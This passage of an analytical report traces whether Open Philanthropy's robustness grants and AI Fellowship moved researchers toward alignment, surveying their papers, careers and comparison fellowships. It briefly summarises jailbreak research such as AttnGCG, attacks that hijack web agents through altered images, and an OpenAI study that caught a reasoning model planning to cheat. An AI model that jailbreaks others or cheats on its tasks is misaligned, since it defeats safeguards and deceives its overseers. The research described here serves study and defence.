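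Xie stayed close to this subject during his first grant. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), by Yutong Bai, Jieru Mei and colleagues, including Xie, compared transformers with CNNs, an older kind of neural network. Transformers had a reputation for being harder to attack, but most of that advantage came from how people trained them, and CNNs resisted attacks about as well with similar training. Transformers did keep an advantage on images unlike those in the training data. The paper is robustness research, which is what the grant paid for, and it shows no sign of a new direction.

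The change came during his second grant, which began in January 2023. Haoqin Tu, Chenhang Cui and colleagues, including Xie, published *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (2023), a set of safety tests for language models that also accept pictures. In *AttnGCG* (2024), Zijun Wang, Tu and colleagues in the same group improved on Zou and Kolter's jailbreak method. A language model gives different amounts of weight, called attention, to different parts of its input. The researchers searched for strings that made a compliant answer more likely and also drew the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. This raised the success rate by several percentage points.

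By 2025 the group was also working on defence. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues collected 1,000 carefully chosen examples of how a reasoning model should consider a safety policy before answering a harmful request. Models trained on them scored 40% better on average across four safety benchmarks and lost only 1.1% on tests of reasoning. This work mainly teaches models to refuse more reliably, and does not address whether a more capable model might have harmful aims of its own.

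The group also continued ordinary vision research. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), Xianhang Li, Tu, Xie and colleagues used a language model to write new captions for about 1.3 billion web images. Better captions help developers train better image models, regardless of their views on safety.

Xie is perhaps the best example of a partial shift. His laboratory added safety research on language models to its existing work, and the second grant may well have made that easier by paying for two students. However, the shift began the year the whole field moved to language models, and *AttnGCG* built directly on a method from Kolter's group. If Kolter's grant helped produce that method, it may have influenced Xie's work too. The two laboratories therefore can't count as statistically independent evidence.

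### Schmidt and Jia: data, generalization and interpretability

Schmidt took a different direction. He had helped to develop adversarial training, but by 2019 he was also studying how classifiers fail on images that nobody has altered to fool them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which he wrote with colleagues including Benjamin Recht and Rebecca Roelofs, tested classifiers on new images collected by following the original test set's procedure as closely as possible. Their accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original ones.

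Around the time of his grant, Schmidt studied why some models cope better with unfamiliar data. OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, was unusually good at this. Alex Fang, Gabriel Ilharco, Schmidt and others tested several possible reasons in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). They compared models that differed in one respect at a time, such as whether they learned from captions, and concluded that the diversity of the training data was the main cause.

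If data make models robust, a robustness researcher has a good reason to build datasets. Schmidt was one of many contributors to *LAION-5B* (2022), in which Christoph Schuhmann, Romain Beaumont and colleagues released links to 5.85 billion captioned pictures. He also worked with Jeffrey Li, Fang and colleagues on *DataComp-LM* (2024), a similar project for text. They compared ways to select web text for training and used the best one to train a fairly small language model, which scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Schmidt has since moved from Washington to Stanford.

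Open Philanthropy could count the 2022 study of CLIP as a success, since the funder's list of topics included reliability on unfamiliar inputs. That case would be harder to make for *DataComp-LM*, whose main result is a cheaper way to train a capable model. Some people who worry about advanced AI would prefer that nobody did such research, because it helps AI systems improve faster. Moving from robustness to data was natural for a machine learning researcher, but it took the work away from alignment.

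Jia was studying language well before his grant. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), which he wrote with Percy Liang, showed how shallow the reading skills of early language systems were. When a distracting sentence that would not mislead a person was added to the paragraphs they were questioned on, the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Jia therefore had no need to switch from images to text when chatbots arrived, so such a switch cannot be mistaken for a turn toward alignment in his case.

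During the grant period, Jia worked on generalization, as planned in his grant description. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022), by Nelson Liu, Ananya Kumar, Jia and others, tested whether models that learn from fewer examples also do better on unfamiliar text. If so, developers could improve both at once. The researchers found the connection for some tasks and some ways of improving a model, but not for others.

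His later papers are more varied. Tianyi Zhou, Deqing Fu and colleagues, including Jia, examined how language models add numbers in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They found repeating, wave-like patterns inside the models. The models used some of these to estimate the size of the answer and others to determine details such as whether it was odd or even. This is interpretability research, which falls within one of Open Philanthropy's categories of alignment work, but a linguist or mathematician with no interest in AI risk might find it just as interesting.

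A second 2024 paper by Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei, Ryan Yixiang Wang and Jia, *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*, helps copyright holders detect whether a language model was trained on their documents. They insert a random string into the documents before publishing them. If a model later assigns that string a much higher probability than other random strings, it was probably trained on the documents. The work might help hold AI companies accountable, but it is not about alignment.

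Jia took up interpretability after his grant began, which was a move toward alignment if interpretability counts as alignment research. If only research on controlling advanced systems counts, these papers show little sign of a shift.

### Tsipras and Santurkar: from Stanford to OpenAI

Tsipras and Santurkar both did their doctorates with Madry, went to Stanford as postdocs with Open Philanthropy's support, and later joined OpenAI.

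Their early work was central to the theory of robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that a developer may have to give up some ordinary accuracy to make a model robust. They proved this for a simple artificial problem. One feature of each input is hard to change and gives the right label with probability p. Many other features each say very little but together are highly accurate, and an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes. A classifier that is wrong on a share δ of ordinary inputs must rely on the weak features if δ is small, and its accuracy under attack can't exceed

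δ · p / (1 − p)

If p is 95% and the classifier is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%.

In 2021, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, including Madry, published *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*. If a classifier had learned to recognize vehicles on roads but failed when there was snow on the ground, the researchers could edit the network directly to treat snow like a road, often using a single example picture. This work moves from finding failures toward understanding and controlling what a model has learned, and Santurkar and Tsipras were doing it by the time they took up their Stanford posts.

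At Stanford they turned to language models before ChatGPT came out. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Shivam Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained small models from scratch on strings of numerical examples. Given a few inputs and outputs of a linear function that was not in its training data, a model could predict the next output about as well as the standard statistical method, without further training. Tsipras was also among the leading contributors to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large project under Liang that tested 30 language models for robustness, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy.

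The two postdocs turned to language models before November 2022, so the arrival of chatbots can't explain the change. Their grants might explain it, but so might their move to Stanford, where many people around them, including Liang, already worked on language. Liang also had safety funding from Open Philanthropy, so the funder may have influenced the postdocs indirectly even if their own grants made no difference.

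Santurkar's best-known paper from this period is about alignment in a different sense. Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put questions from American opinion polls to several language models and compared the models' answers with those of the public. They measured agreement as the average over all questions of

1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers, ordered from one extreme to the other, and W is how far the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the public's. If there are four possible answers, and everyone in a group picks the first while the model always picks the second, the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

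The models' answers differed substantially from those of the American public as a whole. Models trained with human feedback tended to answer more like liberal, educated and wealthy people. The authors called such gaps misalignment, so a keyword search would probably classify the paper as alignment research. It does address whose wishes an AI system should follow, a question that some alignment researchers consider important. But that question is quite different from the problem Open Philanthropy described, which was how to make a much more capable system pursue its designers' aims.

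The pair's work is harder to follow after they joined OpenAI, because companies publish only part of their research and often list hundreds of contributors. Working there does not by itself show that they turned to alignment, since OpenAI employs people to make models more capable as well as safer, and some work does both.

### Later grants from the same funder

A funder's later awards can also be evidence of a shift. If the robustness grants had quickly turned their recipients into alignment researchers, one might expect some of them to have received the funder's alignment grants too.

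In April 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $14,459,002 for alignment projects that used deep learning, the type of machine learning behind modern AI systems. This was more than twice the total for its robustness grants. None of the 14 robustness grantees is among the 24 recipients named in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. The list may be incomplete, since Open Philanthropy introduced it with "Recipients include".

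This is fairly weak evidence that the robustness grantees had stayed away from alignment. Many of them probably still had a year or two of funding left and so had less reason to apply. The main topics of the awards also included measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback and making AI systems truthful, but not adversarial robustness, so a robustness professor would have needed to change topics before applying.

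Some of the money still went to their collaborators. One recipient, Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford, co-wrote Santurkar's study of opinions. Another, David Bau at Northeastern, had worked with Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry on editing classifiers, and later received a further $562,128 to study the inner workings of language models. The two groups of grantees therefore overlapped socially and intellectually, which would have made it easier for alignment ideas to reach the robustness researchers.

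Open Philanthropy funded two of the robustness researchers again, for the same kind of work. Xie's second grant was for adversarial robustness, and Aditi Raghunathan's was for research on adversarial examples. Open Philanthropy evidently did not expect researchers to leave the subject before it renewed their support. Longterm Wiki also lists a $512,000 award to the University of Southern California in 2024, but it doesn't name a researcher, so the award can't count as a renewal for Jia.

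The 2025 call would be a better test, because the three-year grants from 2021 had ended by then and adversarial machine learning was one of the call's topics. Open Philanthropy planned to spend the $40 million within about five months and was willing to spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. The list of winners would show which robustness grantees still wanted to do safety research for this funder. But a grantee could win money by proposing more work on jailbreaks, so the proposals would matter as much as the names.

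### Kinds of shift

The table sorts the seven grantees by how their published work changed. It keeps attacks on language models separate from alignment research.

| Kind of shift | Grantee | Main evidence | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the robustness of image models to attacks and defences for language models | Kolter | Guarantees for image classifiers, then jailbreaks, circuit breakers and safety pretraining | Carnegie Mellon; chair of OpenAI's safety committee; Gray Swan AI |
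| Language model safety added to continuing vision research | Xie | Jailbreaks and safety training, but also captions for web images | UC Santa Cruz |
| From academic robustness research to risk assessment and some alignment research at a company | Madry | Preparedness team, then a study of cheating and hidden reasoning | OpenAI, with a break from May to October 2026 |
| From robustness to training data, with little sign of alignment work | Schmidt | Causes of robustness in CLIP, then datasets for training language models | Stanford |
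| Continued language research, with some interpretability | Jia | Generalization, then how models add numbers and how to detect their training data | University of Southern California |
| From the theory of robustness to the evaluation and understanding of language models | Tsipras, Santurkar | Learning from examples, broad evaluations and the opinions of language models | OpenAI |

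## What became of the funded doctoral students?

Nobody in the first AI Fellowship class clearly moved from another subject into alignment. Most of the seven stayed close to the interests they had when they won, such as game-playing, the psychology of language or robots that learn safely. Several fellows from later classes became prominent in AI safety, but most had described it as their subject before the fellowship began.

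### Interests at entry

Open Philanthropy published a short profile of each fellow when it made the award. The table sorts all 41 fellows by the main interest in their profile.

| Class | Alignment or learning human values | Robustness, reliability or safe operation | Understanding how models work | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | Raghunathan, Berkenkamp | Fong | Maddison, Gauthier, Janner, Brown |
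| 2019 | Milli | Ilyas, Adebayo, Lydia Liu | Kalluri | Gomez, Simchowitz, Karamcheti |
| 2020 | Hendrycks, Perez, Leqi Liu | Ding, Henderson | Tamkin, Lyle, Choi, Fort | Coleman |
| 2021 | Burns, Tan Zhi-Xuan | none | Mu | Davis, Jagadeesan |
| 2022 | Gleave, Laidlaw, Chen, Jenner, Treutlein, Langosco, Huang, Anwar, Jin | Andriushchenko | Kunin | none |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Some fellows could go in a different column. Qian Huang, for example, wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning, which is not quite the same as making a system pursue its designers' aims. But the trend would still be clear if a few fellows were moved. The share who arrived with an interest in alignment rose from none of seven in 2018 to nine of eleven in 2022. Part of the rise comes from the five fellows co-funded by the Future of Life Institute, all of whom are in the alignment column. Without them,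 the 2022 figure would still be four of six.

The early classes are therefore the better test of whether the fellowship drew people toward alignment.

Robustness was a common interest, but usually in a loose sense. About a dozen profiles mention coping with attackers or unfamiliar conditions, but only four (Aditi Raghunathan's, Adam Gleave's, Cassidy Laidlaw's and Maksym Andriushchenko's) explicitly mention adversaries or adversarial robustness.

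Several fellows also worked under professors whom Open Philanthropy was funding separately. Percy Liang advised Raghunathan and Huang. Jacob Steinhardt advised Frances Ding and Meena Jagadeesan, and he and Dawn Song advised Dan Hendrycks. If these students moved toward alignment, it would be hard to say whether the fellowship, the supervisor or the supervisor's grant was responsible.

### Where the first class went

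Three of the seven 2018 fellows went to companies. Janner, who had wanted to reproduce people's flexible problem-solving in machines, was at OpenAI in 2025, working on large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. Brown, who had built a champion poker program, also joined OpenAI to work on reasoning and on systems with several AI agents. Felix Berkenkamp had studied how robots can learn without breaking physical limits. In 2024 he was a research scientist at Bosch and was still interested in safe exploration, according to Bosch's *Our People*.

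The other four work at universities. Raghunathan is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. Maddison is at the University of Toronto, where he studies how the structure of data gives rise to a model's abilities and works on AI for medicine and biology, he writes in *Chris J. Maddison*. Gauthier was studying how people acquire language when he won the fellowship. He is now a postdoc in San Francisco and uses computational models of language to explain brain activity. Ruth Fong teaches at Princeton and develops ways to understand AI models, according to the university's *Ruth Fong*. She did similar work as a student.

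The fellowship's broad mandate did not require anyone to change topic, and a fellow could have concluded that their existing work was the most valuable research. Even so, if the programme had drawn people strongly toward alignment, at least one or two of the four fellows who started furthest from it would probably have moved toward it.

For contrast, the next table adds six fellows from later classes: Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo and Aidan Gomez (2019), Hendrycks and Ethan Perez (2020), and Collin Burns (2021). Perez wanted to develop ways for AI to answer questions that people cannot, and later joined Anthropic to work on safety.

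| Later work | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work at a company | Perez, Burns | Berkenkamp, Adebayo |
| Safety work at a university or non-profit | Hendrycks | Raghunathan, Ilyas, Fong |
| Other AI work | Maddison, Janner, Brown, Gomez | none |
| Research outside AI | Gauthier | none |

Most of the students who might count as working on safety are doubtful cases, so the totals depend heavily on how safety work is defined.

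| What counts as safety | 2018 class | All 13 fellows | The four with robustness interests (Raghunathan, Ilyas, Adebayo, Hendrycks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 0 of 7 | 3 of 13 | 1 of 4 |
| Alignment and attacks on language models | 1 of 7 | 4 of 13 | 2 of 4 |
| All of these, plus reliability, interpretability and safe robots | 3 of 7 | 8 of 13 | 4 of 4 |

Only the 2018 column describes a whole class. The six later fellows are unusually well known, so the other two columns can't be read as rates for the fellowship.

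On the middle definition, the total for the whole programme could be anywhere from 4 to 32 of 41 fellows, depending on the remaining 28. Of those 28, 12 arrived with an interest in alignment. If all 12 kept it, as most of the first class kept their own interests, and nobody else took it up, the total would be 16, or about 39%, though this is only a rough guess.

### Raghunathan: three awards for one subject

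Raghunathan is the only person who received both an AI Fellowship and robustness grants. She was already working on robustness when she applied. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, published in January 2018, she, Steinhardt and Liang trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and proved that an attacker who changed every pixel by up to a tenth of its range could not push the error rate above 35%. Wong and Kolter proved a much stronger guarantee of the same kind.

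Liang's first grant, then in its first year, was meant to support about three graduate students, so Open Philanthropy may already have been paying for Raghunathan's research when it chose her as a fellow. It supported her again after her doctorate, first as a postdoc at Berkeley and then at Carnegie Mellon.

Raghunathan had plenty of other support. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* lists a Google fellowship during her doctorate and a prize for the best thesis, and Schmidt Sciences made her an early-career fellow in 2022. ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan* lists Apple, Google, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Futures among her group's funders. With this record, she would very likely have had a research career without the AI Fellowship, probably in robustness.

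Raghunathan's vocabulary has moved toward safety. Her 2018 profile was about making systems "provably reliable and fair". More recently, TWIML AI's *Aditi Raghunathan* describes her aim as understanding why frontier models fail and improving their "reliability and safety". Some of her examples are more ordinary than that wording suggests. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of a project on AI safety and security, she talks about self-driving cars that meet unexpected construction zones and medical systems that fail when the equipment changes.

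Raghunathan's topics have changed too. ML Anthology's list of her publications includes *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), on attacks against language models that can see and act on web pages. If an agent can send messages or buy things, someone may be able to take control of it by altering a picture on a page. This is a bigger danger than a mislabelled image, and it will grow as agents become more capable.

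The same list includes *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2025), which is about how a language model's performance depends on the number of bits used to store each of its numbers. Developers can use such results to build cheaper models, whatever they think about safety.

Raghunathan has worked on making models reliable for at least eight years, so she is the fellowship's clearest success if its aim was to keep a talented person in robustness. There is much less evidence that the funding changed her direction, since she turned to language models at about the same time as the rest of the field.

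### Ilyas and Adebayo: robustness leads elsewhere

Ilyas entered the fellowship as a first-year doctoral student at MIT, where he worked with Aleksander Madry and helped lead the group's studies of adversarial examples and training data. He is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to *Draft:Andrew Ilyas*, a Wikipedia draft that an editor declined to publish in April 2026.

His later research is mostly about data. The publication list *Andrew Ilyas* includes 2025 papers on tracing a model's output to its training examples more precisely, choosing data for robots that learn by imitation, and auditing privacy. In a privacy audit, researchers plant artificial examples in the training data and check whether the finished model reveals them. He also contributed to studies of the AI supply chain and of how language models behaved during the 2024 US election.

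Much of this could help hold AI developers accountable, and some of it might help alignment researchers find the source of a model's bad behavior. But none of these titles mentions systems that pursue the wrong goals. Like Ludwig Schmidt, Ilyas traced the causes of robustness to the training data and kept working on training data.

Adebayo, who was also at MIT, had already studied interpretability in his master's research, though his profile emphasized robustness, privacy and fairness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), he and colleagues tested a popular way of explaining image classifiers, which is to highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a decision. When they replaced a classifier's learned parameters with random ones, some methods still produced much the same map, so those maps could hardly have been explaining what the classifier had learned.

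He finished his doctorate in 2022 and co-founded Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be understandable from the start. The company raised $9.3 million in its first major funding round, led by the investment firm Initialized Capital. It has since released a language model that produces words that can each be traced to its training data, according to a TechCrunch report summarized by MIT News.

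Adebayo has also worked on concept bottlenecks, another way to build an understandable model. In simplified form:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

Here x is the input, c is a list of scores for concepts that people can recognize, and y is the output. Because y depends on x only through c, a person can see which concepts led to an answer and change a score to see how the answer changes. ML Anthology's *Adebayo, Julius* lists a 2025 paper that applied the idea to designing proteins.

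Open Philanthropy counted interpretability as alignment research, and developers could more easily check a much more capable system for harmful aims if they could follow its reasoning. But Guide Labs describes its goal as AI that experts can "understand, steer, and debug", which a bank or a drug company would also pay for. Adebayo's work counts as safety research if judged by its possible uses, but his reasons for doing it could be entirely commercial or scientific.

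### Hendrycks and Burns: alignment from the start

Hendrycks has probably influenced AI safety more than any other fellow. According to his 2020 profile, which mentioned both performance in unforeseen situations and tests of whether a model shares human values, he aimed to work out what safe AI requires. So he was already working on both robustness and alignment before the fellowship began.

In 2022 Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It is best known for a one-sentence statement from May 2023, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But even Hendrycks hasn't worked only on safety. He also led the development of MMLU, a broad exam that Schmidt and many others have used to measure the capabilities of language models.

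The center also connects the fellowship to the robustness grants. Zifan Wang, a lead author on the 2023 jailbreak paper from Zico Kolter's group, worked at the center at the time. That paper is the clearest sign of Kolter's turn toward language models, so the center, a former fellow's organization, may have contributed as much to that turn as Kolter's own grant did.

Burns won his fellowship in 2021, just before starting a doctorate at Berkeley, and said he wanted to make AI more trustworthy and aligned with human values. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), he, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Steinhardt looked for a way to find out what a model treats as true even if it says something else. They took a yes-or-no question and wrote it out twice, once with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and once with "no" (x⁻). They then trained a small probe, p, to read the model's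 internal numbers for each version and estimate the probability that the answer was true. The probe never saw the correct answers. It learned by minimizing

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small if the probe clearly favors one answer. The two terms add up to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. On average, the probe was about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

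By the end of 2023 Burns was at OpenAI, where he led *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with several colleagues. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the researchers studied an analogy in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. They measured success as

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on labels from the weak model, its supervisor. The ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. In the experiments, the student often did better than its supervisor but usually fell short of the ceiling.

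This is alignment research by any definition, and Burns did the first part of it during his fellowship. Its independent funding may have helped by letting him choose an unusual topic. But he had named alignment as an interest before he arrived, and he was also working with Steinhardt, who had Open Philanthropy money for related problems. At most, the fellowship seems to have sped up or strengthened a commitment he already had.

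### What a job at an AI company shows

Gomez went in a very different direction. In 2019, already well known as one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, he co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. He has since argued that talk of human extinction distracts from more immediate problems with AI. Open Philanthropy had chosen him partly for his interest in AI's long-term effects. He may well still have that interest, but he disagrees with Hendrycks about what those effects are likely to be.

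Gomez counts against the fellowship if it is judged by how many people it brought into alignment. He could count as a success under its stated mandate, which was for fellows to act on their own view of what would improve outcomes from AI, but almost any career would meet that standard.

Brown and Burns better illustrate how little can be inferred about researchers' work from where they are employed. Both went to OpenAI, but Burns worked on supervising future systems, while Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* describes Brown as a leading researcher on reasoning and credits him with helping to create o1, the company's first reasoning model.

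Brown explained the idea in a 2026 lecture at Stanford, *RL for LLMs*. Companies had improved language models mainly by spending more on training them, although a typical answer cost less than a penny to produce. A reasoning model also improves by using more computation on each answer. This made AI systems much more capable, so people who worry about the pace of progress might regret that Brown moved from poker to language models.

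But reasoning models also write out some of their reasoning, which allowed Madry and his colleagues at OpenAI to catch a model planning to cheat. Research that makes models more capable can create new ways to check them, and safety research can make a product easier to sell, so the two are not always easy to tell apart, even from inside a company.

A job on a safety team is better evidence, because it shows that the company thought the person could do safety work and that the person was willing to do it. But it does not show why they took the job, since leading AI companies pay very well and a robustness researcher's experience of breaking models is valuable to any company with a chatbot to protect. Jobs also change quickly, as Madry's did at OpenAI.

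Someone who trains models may raise safety concerns that never appear in a paper, so a job outside a safety team does not prove indifference to safety. For anyone who works at a company, a study would ideally record the team, main tasks and dates as well as the employer.

### Students in Madry's and Kolter's laboratories

The fellowship supported few of the students in laboratories with robustness grants. The grant descriptions rarely identify which students the grants funded, so the students' later careers are only weak evidence of the funding's effects.

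Two of Madry's former students, Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar, went to OpenAI after holding robustness grants of their own. Ilyas, who was a fellow, stayed in academic research. All three received safety funding from the same funder, but none shifted their published work mainly to alignment.

Kolter's students went in more varied directions, perhaps because his group works on machine learning "very broadly", as he puts it, with robustness and safety as a large part of that. Eric Wong, who worked on the early guarantees for image classifiers, is an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania. He works on safe and trustworthy AI, among other areas, with projects ranging from explanations that experts can use to making language models forget copyrighted text. Wong completed his doctorate in 2020, probably before Kolter's robustness grant began, so the grant is unlikely to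 explain his interest in safety.

Jeremy Cohen, the lead author of the randomized smoothing paper, moved away from robustness. In 2021 he, Kolter and colleagues published *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, about the standard method for training neural networks. The method repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters by taking steps that should reduce its error. If the error surface is too steeply curved for the size of the step, the adjustments should overshoot and training should become unstable. In the simplest case, this happens when

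sharpness > 2 / η

where sharpness measures the curvature in its steepest direction and η is the step size. The researchers found that the sharpness typically rose to this limit and then hovered just above it, while the error kept falling over the longer run. This is basic science about how networks learn. It may help alignment eventually, but so might almost any result that explains neural networks.

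Andy Zou moved in the opposite direction. He led the work on automated jailbreaks and circuit breakers, and co-founded Gray Swan AI with Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, another Carnegie Mellon professor. He had written papers with Hendrycks before joining Kolter's laboratory, so he too arrived with an interest in safety.

The laboratories still share people and ideas. Raghunathan, Kolter and Ilyas are now all at Carnegie Mellon, and Raghunathan and Kolter have published together on predicting how models perform on unfamiliar data. They arguably form the kind of robustness research community that Open Philanthropy wanted. But the university had its own reasons to hire them, and Kolter was there long before the grants.

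### How alumni of other safety fellowships compare

Other programmes report that far more of their participants enter AI safety. The largest comparison is Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. About a third came from MATS, which pairs participants with experienced safety researchers. Others came from governance programmes such as GovAI, and a few from Tarbell, a journalism fellowship.

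Clay examined the alumni's LinkedIn profiles, partly by hand and partly with AI tools. He estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He found that 12.4% had done another fellowship before the one he was studying and 11.1% had done another afterwards, so some people who stayed in safety had moved from one temporary position to the next.

The 80% figure is rough. Clay produced it quickly, without a formal definition of safety work, and calls it directional. His sample covers only a third to a half of all alumni, because the rest didn't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it. Suppose the sample covers 40% of alumni, and that only half of the missing 60% work in safety. The true rate would then be

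0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

Clay also estimated that about 30 of the alumni, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He counted members of those safety teams as working in safety, so the estimate depends on how reliably LinkedIn profiles show which team someone is on. The share is still much lower than in the first AI Fellowship class, where it was two of seven (Janner and Brown).

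Surveys by MATS give similar results, but with even stronger selection. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS warned that the alumni who answered a later survey, from 2025, were disproportionately engaged and successful. The categories also overlap, since 94% of respondents in the most recent group counted as working at an AI safety organization and 100% at a frontier laboratory. The figures therefore cannot be used to separate safety work from the rest of what AI companies do.

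If each 2018 AI fellow had an 80% chance of entering safety, the chance that at most one of the seven would do so would be about 1 in 2,700. Under the broadest definition of entering safety, three did, but the chance of three or fewer would still be only about 3%. The gap between the first AI fellows and the alumni of these programmes is therefore unlikely to be luck.

It also isn't evidence that the AI Fellowship did a worse job. MATS and similar programmes mostly recruit people who already want to work in AI safety, give them a few months of training and aim to lead directly to a job. Many participants would have entered the field anyway. The AI Fellowship paid for years of a doctorate on any AI topic, and in 2018 there were far fewer safety jobs to take afterwards. The 2022 class would be a fairer comparison with MATS, since most of its members had also chosen alignment before they were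 selected. For the same reason, a high rate among them would be weak evidence of the fellowship's effect.

The MATS survey suggests how a fellowship might help someone who is already committed. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, while a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference together received 75 mentions. The AI fellows probably needed this kind of help less, because most were already at universities such as Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Oxford, often with well-known supervisors. They may have benefited more from the freedom to choose a topic and the company of other students who took AI's long-term effects seriously, but a list of jobs would not show either benefit.

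## What do the funder and the grantees say about the effect?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy reviewed one of its early contributions to AI safety research and concluded that its money had probably made a relatively small difference. It does not appear to have published a similar review of the robustness grants or the AI Fellowship. Zico Kolter has discussed his views on safety in several talks and interviews, and links changes in those views to progress in AI. In surveys, people who work on AI safety give much more credit to field-building (projects meant to bring people into the field), but these surveys mostly reached people who had stayed in the field.

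### The 2017 review

In the first half of 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It funded 37 projects, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. The projects covered far more than adversarial robustness, but Open Philanthropy has publicly assessed nothing closer to the robustness grants. It published its assessment in April 2017, about a year and a half after the projects began.

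Open Philanthropy contributed mainly to help the field grow, an effect it admitted was hard to measure. It believed the round had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider working on safety, made the subject more respectable and opened lines of research that others could build on. It was unsure how large these benefits were and how much its own grant had contributed to them. The Future of Life Institute would have gone ahead without the grant, so Open Philanthropy thought the marginal effect of its money on these benefits was "probably relatively small".

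The institute reported that the round had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy cited these figures as a rough indication of how many researchers had come across safety ideas, but the figures don't show whether anyone changed their research topic. The papers come to slightly more than one per project, and the workshops include some that grantees attended but did not organize.

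Open Philanthropy's opinions of the projects are more informative, because they include guesses about what would have happened anyway.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's opinion |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 others | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without this round |
| 6 on policy and strategy | At least some were somewhat likely to have happened anyway |
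| 8 by people or organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar work anyway |
| 2 on teaching reasoning skills, by the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | Likely to be valuable |

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects, so Open Philanthropy gave no such opinion on at least eight. It described only nine as both promising and unlikely to have happened without the round. It had little confidence in several of these opinions because it had not evaluated the projects in depth.

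Open Philanthropy looked at the roughly eight projects that had fallen below the funding bar before it decided to contribute, to work out what its money had probably paid for. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The size of the contribution is roughly consistent with eight projects. Many projects ran for three years at an average of around $60,000 a year, or $180,000 in total, so $1,186,000 would have covered six or seven of them.

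Six of the eight projects had good results, which is respectable for projects that nearly went unfunded. But a project can go well without making anyone more committed to safety, and one year is too short to tell whether a researcher will stay in the field. Open Philanthropy was also surprised by how little the projects cost, since $60,000 a year was less than it would have expected to pay for one graduate student. A grant of that size could start a side project but would be unlikely to change a whole laboratory's direction.

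Open Philanthropy worried that some proposals might nominally address AI safety while the researchers continued work they would have done anyway, instead of trying to identify or solve open problems in controlling AI systems or making them reliable. It did not say how many projects it had in mind. A month later it recommended its first grant to Percy Liang, which included frequent conversations and check-ins that may have been partly a response to this problem. The later descriptions of the robustness grants mention no such arrangements.

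The people who judged the round had also helped to run it. Daniel Dewey had worked on it with the institute before he joined Open Philanthropy as the officer responsible for AI risk. Howie Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact and had helped to design budgets for about ten projects. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money, but was less sure it had been worth his time. Staff at the institute also reviewed the text before publication. This could have made the review too favorable. However, the reviewers volunteered that the money had probably done little and that many projects might have happened without it, which people who wanted only to defend their choices would be unlikely to do.

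The round may have had indirect effects that are even harder to measure. Jacob Steinhardt, who was advising Open Philanthropy and later received a large grant from it, used money from the round for a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field. It also suspected a link between the round and a US military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence of one.

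### What the funder has said since

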